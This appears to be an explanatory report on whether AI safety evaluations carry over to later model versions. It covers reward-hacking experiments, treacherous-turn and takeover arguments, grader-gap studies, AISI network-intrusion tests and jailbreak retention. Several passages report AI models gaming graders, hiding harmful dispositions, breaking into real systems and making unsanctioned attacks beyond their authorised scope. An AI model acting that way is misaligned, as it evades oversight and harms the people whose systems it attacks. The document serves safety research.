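In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early systematic attempt to find out whether some reward flaws become harmful only in more capable agents. They studied reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by exploiting a gap between what the reward measures and what its designer wants. They trained agents by reinforcement learning on a flawed "proxy" reward, then scored them on a "true" reward that represented the designer's real aim.

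In the traffic task, the agent controls some of the cars on a simulated highway. In the COVID task, it tightens or loosens social distancing rules in a simulated population based on Austin, Texas. In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane. In the last task, it gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did the true reward fall as agents grew? | Abruptly? |
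|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures average speed instead of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Gives too little weight to health | No | – |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | – |
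| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | – |
| Insulin | Measures health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly at a certain network size. Pan and colleagues call these abrupt changes phase transitions.

The clearest example involves cars joining a highway from a ramp. The designer wanted short journeys, but the proxy reward measured average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and never merge. This raised the average speed, because far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

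The researchers measured capability mainly by network size, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. As a check, they also varied training length, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. More precise control of the cars lowered the true reward while leaving the proxy about the same. More COVID testing, which gave the agent better information, lowered the true reward slightly.

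Capability can grow in more than one way. In Riverraid, when the reward undervalued smooth movement, the true reward did not drop as networks grew, but it did eventually drop with longer training. A developer who tested only larger networks would have missed the flaw. Some Riverraid agents also exploited a flaw that nobody had planted, a simulator bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

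Two of the five drops in true reward are debatable. The larger COVID agents imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but their true reward fell because early restrictions are unpopular. The larger insulin agents reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 extra units, and the larger agents' extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved. Many patients would still prefer the safer treatment. The traffic results are stronger evidence, because few people would want a car that does not join the road.

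### What warning the designers had

Checking that a proxy reward rises and falls with the true reward can miss a bad proxy. Pan and colleagues ran this check on one proxy in each task, and only the merging example showed a negative correlation. In the other tasks the two rewards moved together, even where agents went on to exploit the difference. The correlation was also lower in trained agents than in agents at the start of training, so an early check would have overstated how closely the rewards agreed.

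Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents automatically, by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had approved. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 percent. Every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one of five problems. One scored 88.9 percent on a traffic problem but 45.2 percent on a COVID problem. The exact figures are rough because each problem had only 10 to 23 agents, but no detector was reliable. They concluded that extending past trends is not enough to keep AI systems safe.

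These experiments support the idea of a threshold, but the flaw was in the reward. The researchers trained each agent separately, and nothing suggests that the small agents were disposed to block the ramp but lacked the skill. Training a larger network on the same faulty reward produced different behaviour. Red-teaming the small agents might have found nothing, but someone who read the reward and asked how to maximise it might have spotted the problem.

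The agents were also tiny. The approved network in the merging task had one layer of four units. The experiments show that abrupt changes can happen, but they provide little evidence of how often to expect them in a modern language model.

### Language models that game their tests

Reward hacking is now a routine problem in training language models, but it doesn't simply increase with capability. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write fast programs for graphics processors. A model with 7 billion weights often copied the slow reference program instead of writing its own. It could rarely write a correct program, so the copies were probably the only answers that earned any reward, and training reinforced them. The researchers switched to a more capable model with 32 billion weights. It still cheated sometimes, but less crudely, by speeding up the simple steps and leaving the ones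 worth improving unchanged.

This suggests that hacking depends on how hard a task is for the model. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in text games with planted exploits. Most cheated more as the games got harder. Telling them to obey the rules reduced cheating but did not stop it, and models that remembered earlier games tended to keep cheating once they started. Developers give more capable models harder work, so the rate of cheating on a fixed test could fall from one version to the next while the rate in real use stayed the same.

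Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 of its production exercises that it knew were hackable. *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model learned to cheat and then took seriously harmful actions in simulations when these would raise its score. In tests with no obvious grader and no reward for misbehaving, it appeared aligned. The starting checkpoint never made an unauthorised attack in the same kind of simulation, which suggests that training created the disposition rather than just revealing it. The extra training may also have made the model more skilful, so the comparison doesn't fully separate a new disposition from greater skill.

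OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone had intended.

### The treacherous turn and the sharp left turn

Philosophers and AI researchers predicted abrupt changes of this kind before there was much evidence of them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI whose goals conflict with its makers' goals cooperates while it is weak, because they could otherwise change it or shut it down. It keeps cooperating as it becomes more intelligent, until it is strong enough to succeed without them. Bostrom warned that the safety record until then would be encouraging, because less intelligent systems cause accidents through incompetence and each improvement makes them safer.

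In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described a "sharp left turn", which he expects to happen at some point in AI development. An AI's abilities would start working well across many new domains at once, but the good behaviour it learned in training would not extend as far. The usual analogy is evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but made them intelligent enough to invent contraception.

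The two arguments have different consequences for testing. In Bostrom's argument, the disposition exists before the turn, so someone who could read the AI's internals might find it. Soares's argument does not assume deception. The early good behaviour may be genuine but depend on circumstances that later change, in which case even a perfect examination of the earlier version might find no hidden disposition.

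Both arguments are more worrying if capabilities advance quickly between tests. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Soares co-wrote, cites the game of Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on human ratings, argued in the essay *What failure looks like* that training can produce patterns that seek to expand their own influence and eventually cause sudden breakdowns. Christiano later said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

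Field (2026) explains in *'Sock puppets'* that developers reward models for high scores, which is different from teaching them to help people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that, according to Christiano, models can also notice a test and adjust their behaviour. In an interview described in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't give any single current approach a better than even chance of controlling a superintelligence.

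On this prediction, repairs that work on today's models would stop working once a later model crosses some threshold. Christiano's probabilities are personal judgements. A good safety record over the next few generations of models would not be strong evidence against them, because he expects such a record.

### Evidence that failures decline with capability

Some failures get worse as models grow, then recede as they grow further. In 2022 a group of researchers launched the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. Eleven tasks won prizes, including one in which models had to judge whether a bet had been worth taking when its outcome didn't match its odds. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Wei and colleagues tried the tasks on bigger models. Performance still got worse with size on only four. On six it fell and then recovered,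 and on the last it improved throughout. Extending the original trends would have predicted failures that the larger models didn't have.

A larger and more recent survey, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026), tested safety directly by putting 72 language models in charge of a simulated hospital robot and giving each one 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. On average, the models violated medical ethics in 54.4 percent of cases, but newer models tended to do so less often. The Spearman correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.612, where −1 would mean that every newer model was safer than every older one.

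That figure comes partly from mixing proprietary models with open ones, which were much less safe. Within each group the correlation was weaker but still clearly negative, at −0.403 for proprietary models and −0.463 for open ones. Larger open models were also safer than smaller ones. The improvement was steady for Claude and GPT and less regular for Gemini and Qwen. Across all 72 models, the safer ones were no more likely to refuse harmless instructions, so they hadn't improved just by refusing everything.

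This is good evidence that developers have become better at teaching models to refuse harmful orders. In a 2026 post about simulated tests of AI agents, Anthropic distinguishes obeying such orders from misalignment in which a model pursues its own motives. The hospital survey covers only obedience to harmful orders. A model that recognises those orders more reliably might still cheat to raise its own score.

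Studies of cheating are fairly reassuring. *SpecBench* (2026) evaluated coding agents on both visible and hidden tests. Strong and weak models alike passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger ones did much better on the hidden ones, so they had relied less on tricks. Even the best models did worse on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant overall trend in reward hacking over time and a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. GPT-5 and o4-mini cheated more on ambiguous problems, but there were only nine of these.

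The threshold model can accommodate these results if flaws have an upper limit as well as a lower one. Flaw i would then do harm only when

c_i ≤ C < u_i

where u_i is the capability at which the agent no longer needs the trick or understands why it is wrong. The copying in *Kevin* probably had such a limit. If an upgrade carries an AI past the upper limit of 30 flaws and the lower limit of 5 others, the failure count falls by 25 even though 5 flaws have just become dangerous.

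However, the model has two adjustable limits per flaw, so it can fit almost any trend. It explains little unless someone can estimate the limits in advance. The surveys are evidence against a simple version in which every gain in capability makes AI models less safe on average, but they are much weaker evidence about rare, severe failures, which barely affect an average.

### Measuring a disposition while it is still harmless

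If a disposition exists before it can do damage, testers might measure it on a trivial task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, they studied how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. In one example, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray piece of data suggested that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4.

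Their method uses two copies of the same model. They fine-tune the first on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward one style of Python code and the developer prefers another. The second copy gets the same kind of documents with the preferences swapped. They then set both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculate

grader gap = (how often the first copy uses the style) − (how often the second copy does)

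where "the style" is the one that the grader rewards in the first copy's documents. If the first copy uses it 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 50 points. A model that always followed the grader would score 100, one that ignored both parties would score 0, and one that always followed the developer would score −100. Setting the grader against the developer matters because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it, and adopt the style to please them.

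Højmark and colleagues measured several checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as the user and the developer, stayed small. They also checked the method on models whose dispositions they knew. An open model that had learned to reward-hack had a gap of 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. In short Python tasks, models trained to flatter one authority had their largest gap on that authority.

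Code style is harmless, but the same dependence appeared in tests of honesty. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. What the model had learned about the grader's preferences heavily influenced whether the late checkpoint kept its promise, but had much less influence on the early checkpoint's behaviour.

This is the most direct evidence that testers can follow a disposition from one checkpoint to another before it does harm, but it comes from closely related checkpoints in a single training run. Comparing separate releases would be harder because the invented documents might be more convincing to one version than to the next, which would change the gap even if the disposition were the same. The extra fine-tuning could also have side effects.

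### How to tell whether it is the same disposition

Two different dispositions can produce identical records. Højmark and colleagues cite an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right. One that had learned to seek the coin would also have passed every training level, so only moving the coin could distinguish the two. The grader gap has a similar limit, as its designers acknowledge. A model that wants approval for its own sake would have the same gap as one that seeks approval to protect another goal, until approval and that goal conflicted.

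Descriptive labels can also group different causes together. Anthropic investigated four incidents from 2026 in which its models broke into real systems during security tests, after a mistake had left the tests connected to the internet. It attributed them to biased reasoning and recklessness, and said it had described milder forms of both in reports on earlier models. It therefore considered the failures more severe than before but not new in kind. The models were skilful enough to break in once the mistake gave them the opportunity. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of anything so serious, and biased reasoning had generally been declining across its released models.

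The models behaved differently when Anthropic replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue when it saw signs that nobody had authorised the attack. Claude Mythos 5 was barely affected by stronger hints that the target was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic altered different evidence in each case, so the comparison is not controlled, but it gives some reason to doubt that a word such as "recklessness" names a single disposition.

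A better test would give both versions the same exploit at several levels of difficulty. If the old version uses an easy exploit and the new one uses a hard one, the disposition was probably there already and only the skill has grown. If the old version ignores even the easy exploit, the upgrade probably created the disposition. The main weakness of this test is that a very easy exploit may look like a trap, and a model may behave well only because it recognises the trap.

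A disposition could therefore be an eighth unit of continuity, but only between versions that respond alike to the same changes in belief, difficulty and opportunity. Testers could use it to decide what to look for in a later version, but not to estimate the number of faults, because one disposition can have many thresholds. The traffic experiments also give some support for treating the training recipe as a unit of continuity, which the 150 small models did not, since a flawed reward can create the same incentive in every agent that trains on it. Keeping the system the same preserves less than it seems to, because a more capable model can use the same tools and permissions in ways its predecessor could not.

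## Hacking tests that went from no successes to success in every run

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, tested whether three OpenAI models could break into the same simulated company network. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed. Safety testers would call a failed hacking attempt a null result, because they looked for a dangerous behaviour and did not find it. Sol's null results were accurate, but they poorly predicted what OpenAI's next model could do.

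### What happened on AISI's three networks

AISI tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges, which a model has to work through without human help by chaining many steps together. The Last Ones imitates a small, weakly defended company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. The model did not finish Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so its skill with industrial equipment went largely untested.

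Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished both ranges when AISI tested it about a month later.

AISI also built harder ranges, and the hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build. The Last Ones contains a weak route that AISI planted for models to find, whereas Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for the three OpenAI models, and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) adds the number of runs.

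| Month of report (2026) | Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | none |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
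| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The model's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

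The conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and it had automated protections but no security team watching it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, much as if an attacker already had a foothold. The successes therefore don't show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a well-defended company.

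### What Sol's record had established

If Sol had the same head start as the other two models and no defenders to avoid, its lack of success is stronger evidence of limited skill than it would have been on a harder version of the test. Success under such favourable conditions is weaker evidence of skill.

Luck is very unlikely to explain the contrast with GPT-6.2 Astra. Even if Sol made only three attempts, the chance that all three failures in the 15 runs would be Sol's is 1 in 455 if the two models were equally good. The change on Cooling Tower is less certain. If AISI also gave the April checkpoint ten attempts, and the newer checkpoint was no better, the newer one would still get all three successes about one time in ten.

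A few failed runs are also compatible with a fairly high success rate. If a model has a 20 percent chance of breaking in on each run, it will fail 12 times in a row about 7 percent of the time. At 95 percent confidence, 12 failed runs rule out only success rates above 22 percent. The many actions within each run don't increase the sample size because, as Kaur points out, the whole campaign counts as one trial when an attacker adapts each step to the last.

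Until Astra succeeded, Sol's null results might also have meant only that the network was too hard for every model, since testers had planted no route and could not be sure that any model could get in. Kaur recommends running a test on a reference model known to have the capability, to see how often the test reveals it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra served as that reference by accident. Their successes made Sol's record more informative about Sol, but the record was no longer a useful guide to what OpenAI's best model could do.

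A clean record for Sol, even one from its release date, would in any case have been out of date within three months. OpenAI released Sol in July, and AISI published results from a different test of GPT-6 Astra on September 28. Cooling Tower's clean record lasted about a month, and the model that ended it was still called Mythos Preview. An outsider who tracked versions by name would have had no reason to recheck the April result.

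### Why 520 clean prompts change so little

The same problem affects tests that use prompts, where a clean record can look more impressive because it contains hundreds of trials. Kaur works out how far such a record should change a tester's mind. Suppose the tester wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers to 1 prompt in 1,000 or to 1 in 2,000, and runs 520 prompts without seeing any harm. The chance of that result is

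(1 − 0.001)^520 = 59.4% at the higher rate, and

(1 − 0.0005)^520 = 77.1% at the lower rate.

Dividing one by the other gives 0.77, so the result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by that factor. A tester who first thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a chance of about 44 percent. This small drop is weak grounds for releasing a model. A single harmful answer among the 520 would have multiplied the odds by 1.54, a somewhat larger change in the other direction.

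A clean record is much stronger evidence when harm is common. When comparing rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, 520 clean prompts reduce the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14, because the tester would have expected several harmful answers. Kaur calculates that in a test of this size, a clean record is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer when the higher rate is above about 1.3 in 1,000, and weaker when it is below that. If the higher rate is 1 in 1,000, the tester would need 4,602 clean prompts to reduce its odds tenfold.

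These figures also assume that the prompts are independent, but test designers often write many variations on a few templates. If the prompts come in families of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, Kaur's correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 153 independent prompts. The factor of 0.77 then becomes roughly 0.93, so the tester has learned almost nothing about rare harms.

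### One checkpoint and one way of testing it

Even a factor of 0.77 applies only to the checkpoint that answered the prompts. If the developer retrains the model, and there is an even chance that this changed the harm rate enough to make the old result irrelevant, the factor weakens to about 0.88. Deciding how much of an old record to carry over to a different system is a general statistical problem, and nuclear engineers have worked on a version of it.

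The factor also applies only to one way of testing, since a harm rate depends on how testers elicit and score the harm. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign that would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. If that campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A passive test for harms that occur at a rate of 1 in 1,000 would need about 4,400 prompts to reduce the odds as much. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85 percent of safe models, finding nothing reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A clean result from a campaign with a high success rate is therefore valuable only if the campaign also distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones.

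A change in method can overturn a null result without retraining. In September 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen published a test in which 18 models tried to break into a live network. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos finished, but that a cheap harness, meaning software that organises a model's work, then closed the gap. The original ranking therefore became misleading without any change to the other models' weights.

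AISI acknowledges similar limits in its own tests. Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more computing power or different prompts. In April, Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI therefore describes the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", which also applies to Sol's results. Sol's results show that it couldn't break in under the test conditions, but they are much weaker evidence that nobody could have made it do so.

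### Why success can arrive all at once

Counting only completed attacks hides a model's progress until late. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and the model must get every one right. With a 90 percent chance of success at each step, it will complete the attack only 3 percent of the time (0.9^32). At 98 percent per step, it will complete it 52 percent of the time. A tester who counted only completed attacks would record a run of failures and then a sudden jump in successes, although reliability at each step rose by only eight percentage points. This is a simplification, because real agents can retry a step and some steps are much harder than others.

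Partial scores would have given more warning. Before any model finished The Last Ones, AISI could see how far each one got. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Mythos Preview completed 22, though Mythos finished in only three of its ten attempts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports similar results for the OpenAI models. Of 226 separate hacking challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. Sol could therefore fail every attempt at Zero Energy and still have considerable skill, and a tester who knew it had solved 34 challenges would have been less confident that its successor would also fail.

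The threshold model of reward flaws treats the growth in capability that these scores measure as a single number, C. The scores help estimate how close a model is to a known threshold, but they can't reveal thresholds that nobody has built a test for.

### When an old jailbreak releases a more capable model

An old finding can also become more serious as a model becomes more capable. A jailbreak that gets past a model's safety training gives the attacker access to whatever the model can do. The model may lose some of that ability under the jailbreak, because a complicated disguise makes the request harder to understand. Researchers call this loss a jailbreak tax, and a developer might hope that it limits the damage.

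Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic measured this loss in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They applied the same 28 jailbreaks to Claude models of different strengths and tested the models on five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1 percent of its normal accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking effort, lost 7.7 percent.

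Haiku lost 20.4 percentage points and Opus lost 7.1. Together, the figures imply that, very roughly, a jailbroken Haiku answered 41 percent of the questions correctly and a jailbroken Opus answered 85 percent. Opus's higher normal accuracy accounts for about 31 points of that 44-point gap, and its smaller loss accounts for the other 13.

Neither an attack success rate nor a simple count of faults measures any of this. If a jailbreak got past Haiku's refusals 40 percent of the time and Opus's only 20 percent, 100 attempts on each would produce about 16 correct answers from Haiku and 17 from Opus. The developer would have halved the success rate without reducing the useful help that attackers get.

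The study is a limited guide to upgrades because it compares Opus with Haiku, a smaller, cheaper and weaker model, instead of following one model through its versions. Opus also had extra thinking time. Multiple-choice questions are easier than the long, practical work that a serious attack requires, and in a preliminary test on one such task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost 40 percent of its performance when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues still recommend that developers of the most capable models not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable, which seems right given how small the loss already was on the multiple-choice questions.

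An attacker who got past all of Sol's cyber safeguards would have had a model that could not break into the Zero Energy network under AISI's conditions, while one who did the same to GPT-6.2 Astra might have a model that could, at a median cost of $168. The same jailbreak might work less well on Astra, because OpenAI released it with tighter safeguards, and might also impair the model's hacking. But if a red team had listed the jailbreak for both models, the entry for Sol would greatly understate how dangerous it is on Astra.

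### Failed attempts and demonstrated tendencies

Developers try to make each version more capable than the last, so testers should expect that an attempt that fails now will eventually succeed. Tendencies are less predictable, because a developer who trains a model not to exceed its instructions may succeed, fail or make the problem worse. Finding a tendency in one version is therefore a reason to look for it in the next, but doesn't prove that it is still there.

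GPT-5.6 Sol provides both kinds of evidence. OpenAI disclosed that AISI had found 19 cases of models exceeding the permitted scope in a cyber evaluation that began in July. Two involved Sol, and the others involved another company's models. Sol's failure on Zero Energy gave little idea of what GPT-6 Astra could do, but the two cases involving Sol were a good reason to test whether Astra would stay within the permitted scope.

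OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. But AISI found in September that Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did in the same simulations. Both findings can be correct if the tests gave the model different incentives to exceed its authorisation. Given these results, it is unsafe to assume that this tendency disappeared with the old version or carried over at the same rate.

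It also takes far more testing to show that a tendency has gone than to show that it exists. One unsanctioned attack shows that a checkpoint sometimes makes them. If a new checkpoint still made them in 1 run in 1,000, testers would need nearly 3,000 independent runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one. That many runs as long as Zero Energy's would be very expensive, so testers may have to measure such tendencies in shorter simulations and accept some doubt about whether the results apply to longer ones.

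### What a scheduled re-test covers

Repeating a test on each new version gives testers fresh evidence about the behaviours the test measures. OpenAI, for example, reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on GPT-6 Astra and adds new rounds of automated attacks. Rerunning an existing cyber range is also fairly cheap. At the median cost, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs would have come to about $2,000 in model usage.

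A fixed schedule still leaves gaps. If a developer tests every six months but releases a more capable checkpoint after one month, the last result will be out of date for the other five. A better harness could also appear at any time, as it did in the Booz Allen test, without any change to the model. It would make sense to repeat a test whenever the weights, the tools or the best known method of elicitation changes substantially, and at fixed intervals even if none of them does.

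The test can also stop being useful. Once a model succeeds in 12 runs out of 12, further gains can't raise its success rate, though they may still reduce the time and cost. AISI warned in April that networks without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish the strongest models. Building Zero Energy took five months, and two models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI plans to run the next version of the range both from outside the network and from a foothold inside it, which should show how much the setup error helped. Repeating the current tests can't establish whether these models would get past defenders who respond, because that requires a range that includes such defenders.

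A null result is therefore tied more closely to one checkpoint and one method of testing than to anything larger that carries over between models. Zero Energy is strong evidence against relying on the system, because two models broke into the same network that another had failed to enter. It also counts against treating a clean record as assurance about the developer's process, since Sol and both Astra models came from OpenAI. An attack method may carry over from one model to the next, but testers would have to measure its potential harm again. Tendencies are a better guide to a new version than failed attempts are, provided that testers use them to choose what to test and don't assume that they occur at the same rate.

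## Replacing a reactor protection system: how much an old safety record says about a new system

A nuclear reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when sensors detect a dangerous condition, such as overheating. When the owner replaces an ageing protection system, the old one may have run well for years, while the new one has almost no operating record. Statisticians have worked out how much the old record can count as evidence about the new system. Their method relies on a no-worse claim, which is a stated degree of confidence that the new system fails no more often than the old one. It doesn't assume that any particular fault passes from one system to the other.

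### Looking for the worst prior

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues develop the method furthest in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020). They measure reliability by the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails on a random occasion when it has to act. For a protection system, a demand is an event that requires a shutdown, so a probability of 0.001 means that one required shutdown in 1,000 fails on average.

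Nobody knows this probability exactly. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor describes the uncertainty with a prior, a distribution that weights every possible value, and updates it as test results come in. But an assessor rarely has grounds for a complete prior, and with two systems the prior has to cover every combination of their failure probabilities. Older methods for combining records treat all the systems as products of one common process. Littlewood and colleagues point out that such similarity is hard to demonstrate for software.

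Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs that the evidence can support, such as 99 percent confidence that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands. Many priors fit those beliefs. The method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result, so any other prior that fits would give a result at least as good.

This caution applies only to the question the assessor asked, because a different claim, or a different statistical model of how failures occur, can have a different worst prior (Salako and Muhammad, 2025, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*).

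### How a small doubt swamps a long record

In the simplest case, the assessor knows the old system's probability of failure, p, and has confidence c that the new system is no worse.

With probability c, the new system fails with probability p at most, so the worst possibility is exactly p. With probability 1 − c, it is worse than the old system, and the assessor has said nothing about how much worse. The worst possibility is then that it fails every time. Averaging the two gives an upper bound on the new system's expected failure probability:

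c·p + (1 − c)·1 = 1 − (1 − p)c

If p is 0.001 and the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one, the bound is 0.001. The bound rises to about 0.011 at c = 0.99 and about 0.101 at c = 0.9, so a 10 percent doubt about the replacement makes it about 100 times the old failure probability. A better old record would hardly help, because the bound at c = 0.9 would be 0.1 even if the old system never failed.

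Doubt about the old system raises the bound further. If the assessor is only 99 percent sure that the old system's failure probability is at most 0.001, the bound at c = 0.9 rises from 0.101 to 0.111. The two doubts add up because they may concern different cases. The new system may be worse than the old one in 10 percent of cases, and in another 1 percent it may be no worse than an old system whose own failure probability was above 0.001.

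### What a few tests of the new system add

Nobody would install a protection system that fails every time, and a single successful test rules that case out. Suppose that the new system passes n tests, which are a random sample of the demands it will meet in service, and fails none. The expected failure probability is now

[c·p(1 − p)^n + (1 − c)·z(1 − z)^n] / [c(1 − p)^n + (1 − c)(1 − z)^n]

where z is the new system's failure probability if it is worse than the old one. The term (1 − z)^n is the chance that such a system passes every test. If z is large, the system would almost certainly have failed at least one. If z is tiny, the system does little harm. The method therefore looks for the value in between that makes the whole expression largest. After ten tests, that value is roughly one in ten.

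Littlewood and colleagues work through a case with 99 percent confidence that the old system's failure probability is at most 0.001, and 90 percent confidence that the new one is no worse. Subtracting the 1 percent doubt about the old system from the 90 percent confidence lowers c in the formula from 0.90 to 0.89.

| Tests passed without a failure | Bound on the expected failure probability |
|---|---|
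| 0 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.00513 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 |

Ten tests cut the bound by a factor of more than 20. But no number of tests can bring it below 0.001, because the assessor accepts that the old system could be exactly that bad and the new one just as bad.

To lower the bound, the assessor has to state a belief that the old system may be much better than 0.001. If the assessor is 50 percent confident that the old system has no faults, 10,000 clean tests reduce the bound to 0.000037. An assessor might defend such a belief for a simple protection system, but it would be very hard to defend for a language model, since red teams nearly always find some way to make one fail.

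### Why the old system's distribution is an optimistic prior

An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might simply use the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this becomes optimistic once the new system starts passing tests, even though it seems cautious to give the new system no credit for being better.

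As a simplified example, suppose the old system's failure probability is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.0001, and the new system passes 1,000 tests.

1. The shortcut gives the new system the same two possibilities. A system that fails with probability 0.01 would pass 1,000 tests only about four times in 100,000, so the tests practically eliminate that case. The expected failure probability falls to 0.0001.
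2. The no-worse claim also allows the new system to be better than the old one. Suppose that it fails with probability 0.001 in the case where the old system fails with probability 0.01, and is just as good as the old system in the other case.
3. A system that fails with probability 0.001 has a 37 percent chance of passing 1,000 tests, so the tests no longer eliminate the bad case. The expected failure probability is 0.00036, more than three times the shortcut's answer.

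The new system in step 2 is never worse than the one in step 1, yet the same clean tests leave more reason to worry about it, because the improvement made the bad case harder to detect. The shortcut is optimistic because it assumes that a bad new system would be bad enough to fail the tests.

The error grows as tests accumulate. Littlewood and colleagues give a full distribution for an old system with an average failure probability of about 0.001. After 100,000 tests without a failure on a new system that is certainly no worse, their bound is 0.000026. Updating the old distribution directly would give 0.000009, about a third of that. An AI developer would make the same mistake by starting from the last model's estimated harm rate and lowering it with every clean test of the next model.

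### Restarting the count after a fix

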